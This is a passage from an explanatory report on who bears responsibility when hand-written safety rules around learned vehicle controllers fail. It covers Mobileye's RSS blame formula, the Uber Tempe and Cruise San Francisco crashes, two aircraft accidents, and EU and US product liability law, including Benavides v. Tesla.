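In the third case, the truck's share is 0 because its only option in the model is to carry on in its lane. If the truck could have avoided the crash by braking, it might have received half, like the motorcycle. The judgement that a truck on a highway need not brake for merging traffic is reasonable, but it is an assumption of the model, not a result of the calculation.

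Computing time is another limitation. The two-vehicle cases took three seconds or less, and the three-vehicle case took 88 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. To shorten it, Niu and colleagues propose first ruling out vehicles that could not have reduced the risk by acting differently.

### A formula that defines blame

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases responsibility on duties instead of causes. Under its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), each driver has duties defined in advance, and whoever fails to meet them is responsible.

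Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take a billion hours of driving, or roughly 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every software change. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) called this argument a straw man, since nobody had demanded that much driving before a car could go on sale.

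RSS consists of five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. A car can check every command from a learned controller against these rules while driving, so RSS can serve as an interlock.

The first rule requires a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

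*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a**ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes only at *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front car brakes as hard as *b*<sub>max</sub>. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For a stationary person ahead and a truck that does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the warehouse truck's stopping distance, 0.3*v* + *v*²/4.

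If the gap falls below the minimum, each car has a "proper response". The rear car must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, whichever party did not respond properly is responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars on a multi-lane road will not collide if they all respond properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for cars following one another. There is no comparable proof that RSS assigns responsibility correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an independent introduction, points out that the principles of responsibility are not formally defined, so the argument for that part is informal, though still useful for explaining the rules to the public and attributing liability.

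### Who chooses the numbers?

Mobileye's rules would be used to judge technology that the company itself sells. EE Times reported that the proposal had raised questions about how an industry could define safety for its own product, and whether safety was the same as "assigning faults". Mobileye's paper on implementing RSS gives critics some reason for suspicion. In it, the company promises that a car using the model "will never cause an accident", and hopes for a "seal of safety" that would let manufacturers limit their risk.

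A small change in the numbers can move the blame from one car to the other. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 33 metres apart. The response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared and *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car keeps its speed for half a second, then brakes at 4, and hits the front car at about four metres per second.

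If *b*<sub>max</sub> is 8, the minimum distance is 40.4 metres, so the rear car was too close and is to blame. If *b*<sub>max</sub> is 6, the minimum distance is 32 metres, so the rear car was far enough back and responded properly, and the front car is to blame for braking too hard. A manufacturer whose cars tend to follow closely would prefer a *b*<sub>max</sub> of 6.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators, not the manufacturer, should set the response time and the braking limits, with different values for wet roads if necessary. A presentation at NIST, the US standards institute, likewise offered RSS to regulators as an open benchmark that does not depend on any company's technology. Public values would be an improvement on the threshold in an ordinary interlock, which may be known only to the engineer who wrote it.

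The rules also don't always favour the manufacturer. In the first version of the paper, a car that hits a pedestrian is to blame unless it was stationary, the pedestrian ran into its side, or the pedestrian was moving unreasonably fast. A later version adds a duty to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page says a car should even cross a lane line to do so, provided it doesn't cause another collision. This partly answers the complaint that a car could be blameless without being safe.

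Setting the numbers publicly therefore answers much of the objection, but only if regulators choose them independently and can change the rules. The guarantee covers only how the car plans its movements, not errors in sensing.

RSS also assigns fault only to vehicles and does not divide it among the companies that supply and use them. If it governed the warehouse truck, with *b*<sub>min</sub> set at two metres per second squared, the truck would be at fault in the mopped aisle because it braked at only one. The verdict would be the same whether the integrator had left wet floors out of the manual or the warehouse company had ignored the manual's warning about them.

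## Who was held to account in real accidents involving safety rules?

Under a formula such as Mobileye's, a vehicle can be at fault, but only people and companies can pay a fine, lose a permit or go to court. Accidents involving two self-driving cars and two aircraft help show who faces these consequences. In each, a hand-written safety rule worked as its designers intended and still contributed to the harm.

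### Tempe, 2018: a rule that delayed braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV approached at about 45 miles per hour. Uber was testing the self-driving system that steered it, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. Uber's software, which included several learned components, classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed,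 the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and two hand-written rules then applied. The first, called action suppression, held back braking for one second if avoiding a collision would take very abrupt braking or a deceleration of more than seven metres per second squared. The pause was meant to let the software check that the danger was real and let the driver take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the pause began. Uber had added the rule because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

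The second rule applied when the pause ended. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing only the pause might not have made much difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Braking as hard as permitted over that distance would have slowed it to about 18 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles per hour.

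The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was the closest thing in the car to an independent interlock, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The warehouse truck had a similar problem on the ramp, where two controllers shared one set of brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with the emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the car missed her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour the other three times.

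Because the Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was restricted, the safety driver was the main protection against a collision. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The driver had looked down towards a phone streaming a television show for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers weakly and failed to guard against complacency, Herzberg had chosen to cross there, and Arizona had not overseen testing sufficiently. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

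None of this is a legal verdict. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars using its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. The attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a short letter that gave no reasons. The case against the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving Vasquez alone in the car, and said that Vasquez had been reading work messages, not watching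 television. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, and Arizona stopped Uber's tests.

### Mapping the roles behind the crash

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York used the Tempe crash to demonstrate their method for mapping roles. An analyst first lists the people, institutions and AI components involved, then links each one to its tasks and to anything it produces or uses, such as a collision warning. The analyst labels each of these links with a type of responsibility, such as role or causal responsibility, and adds other links to show who is subordinate to whom.

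The first diagram shows how everyone was supposed to work. The analyst then checks each task against a list of guidewords, which are prompts for thinking about what could go wrong. Engineers have long used guidewords to review chemical plants, where "too much" might prompt someone to ask what happens if a valve lets in too much of a chemical. The York guidewords are about people's tasks as well as equipment. Applied to the warehouse truck, they would pick out problems such as these:

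| Guideword | Example from the truck |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | The manual requires a brake test but does not give the braking strength that the interlock assumes |
| Misassigned | The human overseer has to stop a truck faster than a person can react |
| Overloaded | The mechanic has four hours for eight hours of tests |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The network and the interlock both command the brakes |
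| Missing | Nobody tells the interlock engineer that cleaners mop the aisles |
| Early, late or out of order | The developer announces a retrained network after it has reached the trucks |
| Incorrect | The mechanic signs for tests that never took place |

After an accident, the analyst makes a second diagram, adding the guidewords that apply and changing the labels on the links. A machine's link can never be labelled moral or legal. For the Tempe accident, "warning of collision" became "late warning of collision", and the label on the driving system's link to it changed from role to cause.

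Ryan and colleagues also made a table of the findings and their legal outcomes. They judged that each of the following helped cause the crash.

| Contribution | Party | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Not watching the road | Safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver | Uber | Not tested |
| Inadequate risk analysis | Uber | Not tested |
| Switching off automatic braking | Uber | Not tested |
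| Lack of safety culture | Uber | Not tested |
| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | None |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |

"Not tested" means that no court ruled on any of Uber's four contributions, not that Uber was cleared. The prosecutor did not charge Uber, and the family settled its claim. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to answer important questions about civil liability. They found no specific legal duty that Uber had broken, and for three of the four contributions they could point only to established good practice.

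The table has no separate row for the rules that limited braking by Uber's own system, even though the NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. A method that starts from roles can miss a specific design rule unless someone lists writing that rule as a task.

Assigning moral responsibility also takes judgement. In the first version of the method, Ryan and colleagues gave Uber only causal responsibility for the inadequate risk analysis. Staff had been under pressure to deliver and discouraged from raising safety concerns, so the failure may not have been voluntary. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, bases moral responsibility on answerability. Someone is answerable for an action if others can reasonably ask them to justify it, even if they turn out not to deserve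 blame. On this version, Uber is morally responsible but could offer the pressure on its staff as a justification.

The later version seems better suited to the Tempe crash. Pressure may excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but the company could have reduced that pressure and can fairly be asked why it didn't. The method still needs testing on accidents that have not happened yet, because Ryan and colleagues already had the NTSB's findings when they drew the Tempe diagrams.

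### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove off with her trapped underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timeline from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian first walked across the robotaxi's lane. A learned component predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived, so the car accelerated by eight miles per hour while she was still in it. She then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide.

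After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. The car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but the software first commanded braking about half a second later. It did so because something in the road ahead might be a person, not because it was still tracking a pedestrian. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

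Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions and come to a stable stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The collision-detection software wrongly registered an impact from the side. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff were connected only after the car had started to move, and it did not need their permission. It might have continued for 100 feet, but one of its wheels began to spin against the pedestrian's legs. A different safeguard responded to the wheel slip and stopped the car, which still had not detected a person underneath.

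The pull-over was a fallback, and its safety depended on what the car had hit. Leaving a live traffic lane makes sense after a minor scrape with another car, but the car needed to stay where it was when a person was underneath it. Koopman argues that because the car had recently lost track of a pedestrian, it should have had to wait for a remote operator's approval before moving.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes on Cruise's behalf and found no hardware or software failure, but it conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. The other investigation, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, examined what Cruise had told the authorities and left vehicle safety to engineers. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator.

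Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete, because a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to other people's bad driving. The law professor Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's, although both companies were its clients.

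By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Some of them briefed regulators that day without mentioning it. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel accepted that Cruise meant the video to disclose the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, a false written record. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was charged with doing so intending to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

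Several of the consequences for Cruise had more to do with its reporting than with the crash:

| Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Recall affecting 950 vehicles, November 2023 | The crash: pulling over when the car should have stayed still |
| Suspension of California driverless permits, October 2023 | At least partly reporting: not disclosing the dragging |
| $1.5 million regulatory fine, September 2024 | Reporting: incomplete crash reports |
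| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | Reporting: a false record |

The recall figure comes from NHTSA, and the reason for the suspension from a statement by Cruise.

 

*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports both fines. The criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Under such agreements, prosecutors eventually drop the charge if the company complies with the terms. Of the four consequences, only the recall dealt solely with the pull-over, and a recall requires a company to fix a defect but does not punish it for creating one.

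Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. A layoff that large must have included many people who had no part in designing the pull-over or briefing regulators.

### Warsaw, 1993, and South Carolina, 2008: aircraft that registered as airborne

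*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018) describes both accidents. Human pilots were flying the two aircraft, and neither had a learned controller, so these accidents are evidence only about interlocks.

The airliner in Leveson and Thomas's example, whose software blocked reverse thrust on a wet runway, was a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in September 1993. The software used two thresholds to detect a landing: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg, and a wheel speed of 72 knots. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water. The wheel brakes did not work for four seconds, and the thrust reversers did not work for nine. The pilots could not override the software. By the time the reversers deployed, the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end and caught fire. Two people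 died and 51 were seriously injured.

Airbus responded by lowering the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The software could then register a light touchdown sooner, but it had less protection against registering a landing too early. The interlock engineer faces the same kind of choice when setting the truck's braking threshold.

In September 2008, the tyres of a Learjet 60 disintegrated during take-off in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. Debris damaged the sensors that showed whether the aircraft was on the ground, so the computer registered it as airborne. The computer did not carry out the pilots' command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Both pilots and two passengers died, and the other two passengers were seriously injured.

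The Warsaw accident resembles the truck's collision on the wet floor, because the rule did not fit the conditions. The Learjet accident is closer to the dirty-sensor case, because the rule received false information. In both accidents, the pilots were in charge of the aircraft but could not make it do what they commanded.

Investigators sometimes hold the designers and approvers of a system responsible in their findings. Thomas also describes a battery fire on a Boeing 787. To protect the aircraft, the power system shut down electronics, including the computer that controlled ventilation, and smoke entered the cabin. The NTSB attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a battery short circuit, and to the US aviation regulator's failure to notice the omission. Thomas stresses that Boeing had followed every applicable standard. An engineer can therefore meet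 the usual standard of care and still leave out a requirement that investigators later consider essential.

### Where the penalties fell

The four rules had different purposes, but each relied on a condition that was false on the day.

| Accident | What the rule was meant to prevent | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Violent braking after a false alarm | An attentive driver |
| San Francisco | A stopped car blocking traffic after a collision | A correct identification of the impact |
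| Warsaw | Reverse thrust in the air | Firm contact between the wheels and the runway |
| South Carolina | Reverse thrust in the air | Working landing-gear sensors |

In the two car cases, the criminal penalties were for conduct that was comparatively easy to prove. Phone records and a camera showed what the safety driver was doing, and investigators could compare Cruise's written report with its video. To show that a braking pause or a pull-over was negligent, a prosecutor would have to establish what a careful engineer would have done instead, which is difficult because, as Ryan and colleagues observe, the field has little agreement on good practice.

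This does not make the penalties wrong. By the NTSB's account, an attentive driver could probably have avoided hitting Herzberg or reduced the force of the impact. Regulators also cannot correct a dangerous fallback if its maker hides what it did. But punishing the driver would not have made the next test car safer if it had the same design. Uber itself changed the design. It phased out the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car.

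These four accidents cannot show how often safety rules cause harm or who is usually held to account. They are well known partly because a rule went wrong in an instructive way, while a rule that prevents a collision seldom leads to a public investigation. The evidence is also uneven, since an independent agency investigated the Tempe crash but much of the published detail about San Francisco comes from firms that Cruise hired. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco also predate the systems that Waymo described in 2025 and 2026, in which part of the safety layer is learned, so investigators may not find a written rule to examine when such a layer fails.

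## Who is liable in law?

A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a safety rule was written carelessly, but someone who sues for compensation may not have to prove carelessness. Under product liability law, the claim depends on whether the product was defective. Legal systems differ on which companies are liable and how much each may have to pay.

### Compensation in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that a company first supplies or puts into service after 8 December 2026, so a truck sold in 2025 stays under the old rules.

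Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured worker must prove that the truck was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove negligence. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or falls short of what the law requires. In the worn-brake accident, it was hard to say whether a careful engineer would have made the truck measure its own braking. A court applying the directive would instead consider whether people are entitled to expect a truck to detect weak brakes. The weekly test in the manual would help the integrator's case, but the foreseeable chance that some sites would skip it would weaken that case.

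The directive treats software as a product, whether hand-written or learned. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. If the truck's interlock comes from an outside supplier, the worker could therefore sue the model developer, the interlock supplier and the integrator. The integrator is liable for the whole truck, including any defective component it built in. The other two are each liable if their own component was defective and made the truck defective.

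When a product exists to prevent damage, as the interlock does, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. A missed demand therefore counts against the interlock even if its supplier never promised better than one miss in 10,000, although the court must also weigh other circumstances.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the worker can claim the whole sum from any of them, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Suppose the broken ankle costs the worker €60,000 in lost wages, treatment and pain. The worker can collect all of it from the integrator, which may then try to recover part of it from the other companies. Shares like those from the Shapley value could matter only in this later dispute.

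The mechanic's false signatures would not reduce the worker's compensation either, because a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the injured person's own fault can. The warehouse company neither made nor sold the truck, so it is not normally liable under the directive, though it may be liable as an employer under other rules. If the company replaced the network without the integrator's agreement and put the truck back to work, a court might treat it as a manufacturer.

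A contract cannot limit the worker's claim, but it can affect who ultimately pays. An integrator may agree not to recover anything from a software supplier that was a small enterprise (roughly, one with fewer than 50 staff) when it released its component. A start-up that trained the truck's network could then pay nothing if the worker sued only the integrator.

### Updates, learning and proof

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than a truck whose network changes every month. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has control if it consents to another company's updates, or even if it is only able to supply updates.

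Several companies could be liable for the truck whose retrained network made 40 demands a day on its interlock instead of two. The integrator is liable if it agreed to monthly updates and one of them makes the truck defective, even if nobody at the company examined that update. The developer is also liable if the new network is a defective component. The interlock supplier could face a claim even if it changed nothing. If it can send trucks a longer braking threshold but never does, it cannot excuse an unsafe threshold by saying that the problem appeared after sale.

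Brake wear is different because it is a change in hardware. The integrator could argue that the brakes were sound when the truck left the factory. The worker's best reply would be that the truck was defective from the start because it could not detect weak brakes.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If twelve trucks learned from one another overnight and began cornering faster, the integrator could not defend them by showing that they cornered slowly when delivered.

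A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict or remove this defence. The truck's developer would struggle to use this defence for a network that had come to depend on its interlock, because Hamilton and colleagues published evidence of such dependence in 2022.

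Few injured workers could find a defect in a neural network alone. A worker with a plausible claim can therefore ask the court to order disclosure of evidence such as the developer's test results, the supplier's braking assumptions and the integrator's logs. If a defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A truck that drives into someone standing in plain view on a dry floor has obviously malfunctioned. The case of the truck on the wet floor is less clear because all its components met their specifications.

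The court must also presume a defect if the worker shows that one is likely but, even after disclosure, still faces excessive difficulty proving it because the technology is complex. It can presume the causal link in the same way. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions with their own evidence.

The theorem of Mehmood and colleagues implies that if an interlocked truck has a collision, at least one condition for its safety guarantee was false. The worker could use this as evidence of a defect somewhere in the truck, without knowing which component was defective. That might be enough for a claim against the integrator, unless the warehouse company made the condition false, for example by bypassing an interlock. It would be weaker evidence against the developer alone.

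### The component maker's defence

The model developer and the interlock supplier have a defence that the integrator lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to its manufacturer's instructions. The table shows how strong this defence would probably be in four of the truck's accidents, assuming a court found the truck defective in each.

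| Accident | Model developer | Interlock supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The truck rolls back on the ramp | Strong: the integrator never explained how the interlock returns control of the brakes | Strong: the integrator never explained that the network might leave the brakes off |
| The shared detector misses a crouching worker | Weak if the detector misses more people than the developer reported; stronger if the mistake was relying on it alone | Strong if the integrator specified the shared detector |
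| A retrained network makes 40 demands a day, and the interlock misses one | Weak, unless the integrator asked for more speed and accepted the extra demands | Fairly strong if the interlock is as reliable as promised |
| The truck slides on a wet floor | Strong: the integrator relied on others for the braking distance | Weak if the supplier chose the braking figure; strong if the integrator did |

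The company using the defence has to prove it, so good records are valuable. For example, a developer who told the integrator how many demands to expect, and kept the reply, can show that the integrator accepted the risk.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a navigation network would therefore owe the worker nothing under the directive, but the integrator that put the network into a truck would be liable for the harm.

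### Does an interlock exempt the controller from Europe's AI rules?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements that AI systems it classes as high-risk must meet before sale. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. An AI system inside a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the machine. Classification can also affect compensation, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule.

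In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The term still covers a component that "fulfils a safety function", or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or endangers property. The regulation adds that a component has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" of this kind. It also excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, among other things, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

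The truck's learned detector is easy to classify as a safety component when the interlock depends on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists a similar component, a vision system that detects people near a robot and triggers a safe stop. The hand-written braking rule is also easy to classify, because the AI Act does not treat rules defined entirely by people as AI, and machinery law covers it instead. The network that chooses the truck's speed is harder to classify, because its maker intends it only to move pallets efficiently.

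The argument for exempting this network depends on what the finished truck does when the network fails. Under the European Commission's draft, software counts as a safety component only if its failure is more than a theoretical possibility and would endanger someone in the context of the product. In one of the draft's examples, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if the appliance's design lets a failure cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. By the same reasoning, the network would not count as a safety component in a truck with a good interlock, because the interlock turns the network's bad commands into unnecessary stops that delay work but do not injure anyone.

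The case against exemption relies on the same draft, which defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. A network that drives at people makes it necessary for the interlock to act more often, and the interlock sometimes fails to act. The draft also lists lane assistance as a possible safety component because it could steer a car into a collision. This applies even if the maker intends it only to improve the driver's experience, and even though the driver is supposed to be watching and can correct the steering.

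The case against exemption is stronger for the warehouse truck, because a miss is a realistic possibility even at two demands a day. Exemption would be easier to justify if the interlock had its own sensors and its supplier had shown that it could withstand the network's worst commands. But the question remains open, because the draft does not discuss a separate interlock and still quotes the older definition.

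A network that counts as a safety component is high-risk only if the truck also needs outside assessment. European machinery law requires such assessment for systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A network that only chooses speeds may not perform a safety function in this sense. Lawyers could also dispute whether a network still evolves after training ends.

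The Digital Omnibus also largely moved machinery from the AI Act to its own law, the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but the European Commission must add the requirements for those systems to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products. So none of these requirements applies to the truck yet.

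The move could also weaken one useful duty. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. This is close to what the truck's developer owes the integrator. But this duty is not on the European Union's list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the integrator will have to negotiate for the developer's figures on its own.

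### Design defects and components in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

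The injured worker would therefore have to propose a better design for the truck. This is easy for the ramp accident, because a spring-loaded brake would have held the truck. For the wet floor, the worker might propose a braking threshold of 2.8 metres. The integrator could reply that this would cause too many unnecessary stops on dry floors, but would find it harder to dismiss a setting that lengthens the threshold only after a cleaner has mopped.

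An alternative design for a neural network is harder to propose. The worker's expert might suggest different training data or a larger penalty for interventions, but would have to show that the resulting network would have slowed down in time. A change to the interlock is easier to test, because anyone can recalculate the stopping distance with a different threshold. A claimant may therefore prefer to criticise the interlock, or to argue that the truck needed another one, even if the network gave the dangerous command.

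Some states do not require claimants to show an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require one in 2015 and kept a test based on what consumers expect, though claimants there can still use an alternative design as evidence.

Under the component-parts doctrine, a company whose component ends up in a dangerous product is generally liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into the product and that integration created the defect. A developer who sells a general-purpose navigation network and takes no part in integrating it into a truck is therefore well protected.

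Good safety engineering requires a developer to study the truck's logs, test the network with the interlock and adapt it to that particular vehicle. Under this rule, that work could amount to substantial participation, so a more careful developer could be easier to sue if the combination turns out to be defective. The European defence has no such condition, because it depends on where the defect came from, not on how closely the companies worked together.

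Under comparative fault, a jury divides fault among those who contributed to an injury, including the injured person. In most states, an injured person who bears about half the fault or more recovers nothing. States differ on whether each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a jury awards the worker $60,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the integrator and 40% to a developer that has gone bankrupt. The worker gets $36,000 in states where each defendant pays only its own share. Under the European directive, the integrator would owe the full $60,000.

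### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. The first jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash came in a case mainly about whether the car should have had another hand-written limit.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour because it was not on a highway. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or apply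 its emergency brakes. The car went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads. But Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere, including on county roads like this one. Bolado (2025), in *Expert Calls Tesla Autopilot Defective For Lack Of Geofencing*, reported an expert's testimony that this made the system defective. Geofencing would be a very simple interlock that checks the car's location and keeps Autopilot from engaging outside approved roads. Tesla seems to have been able to build this, because the software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways.

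Tesla blamed the driver and had good evidence. McGee admitted knowing that it was the driver's job to notice stop signs, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. A driver without Autopilot might have reached for the phone too. On this view, the missing limit was not a cause of the crash.

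The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and confused about what the car could do. McGee testified to expecting it to stop for a parked car. Their other main criticism was of how Autopilot monitored drivers. In three months it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattention. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. The safeguard was therefore easy to bypass, and Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's access.

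In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation against Tesla, but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court held jurors could reasonably find Autopilot's design defective because it let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. Stempel (2025) reported the judge's view that driving unsafely did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, particularly given that McGee expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

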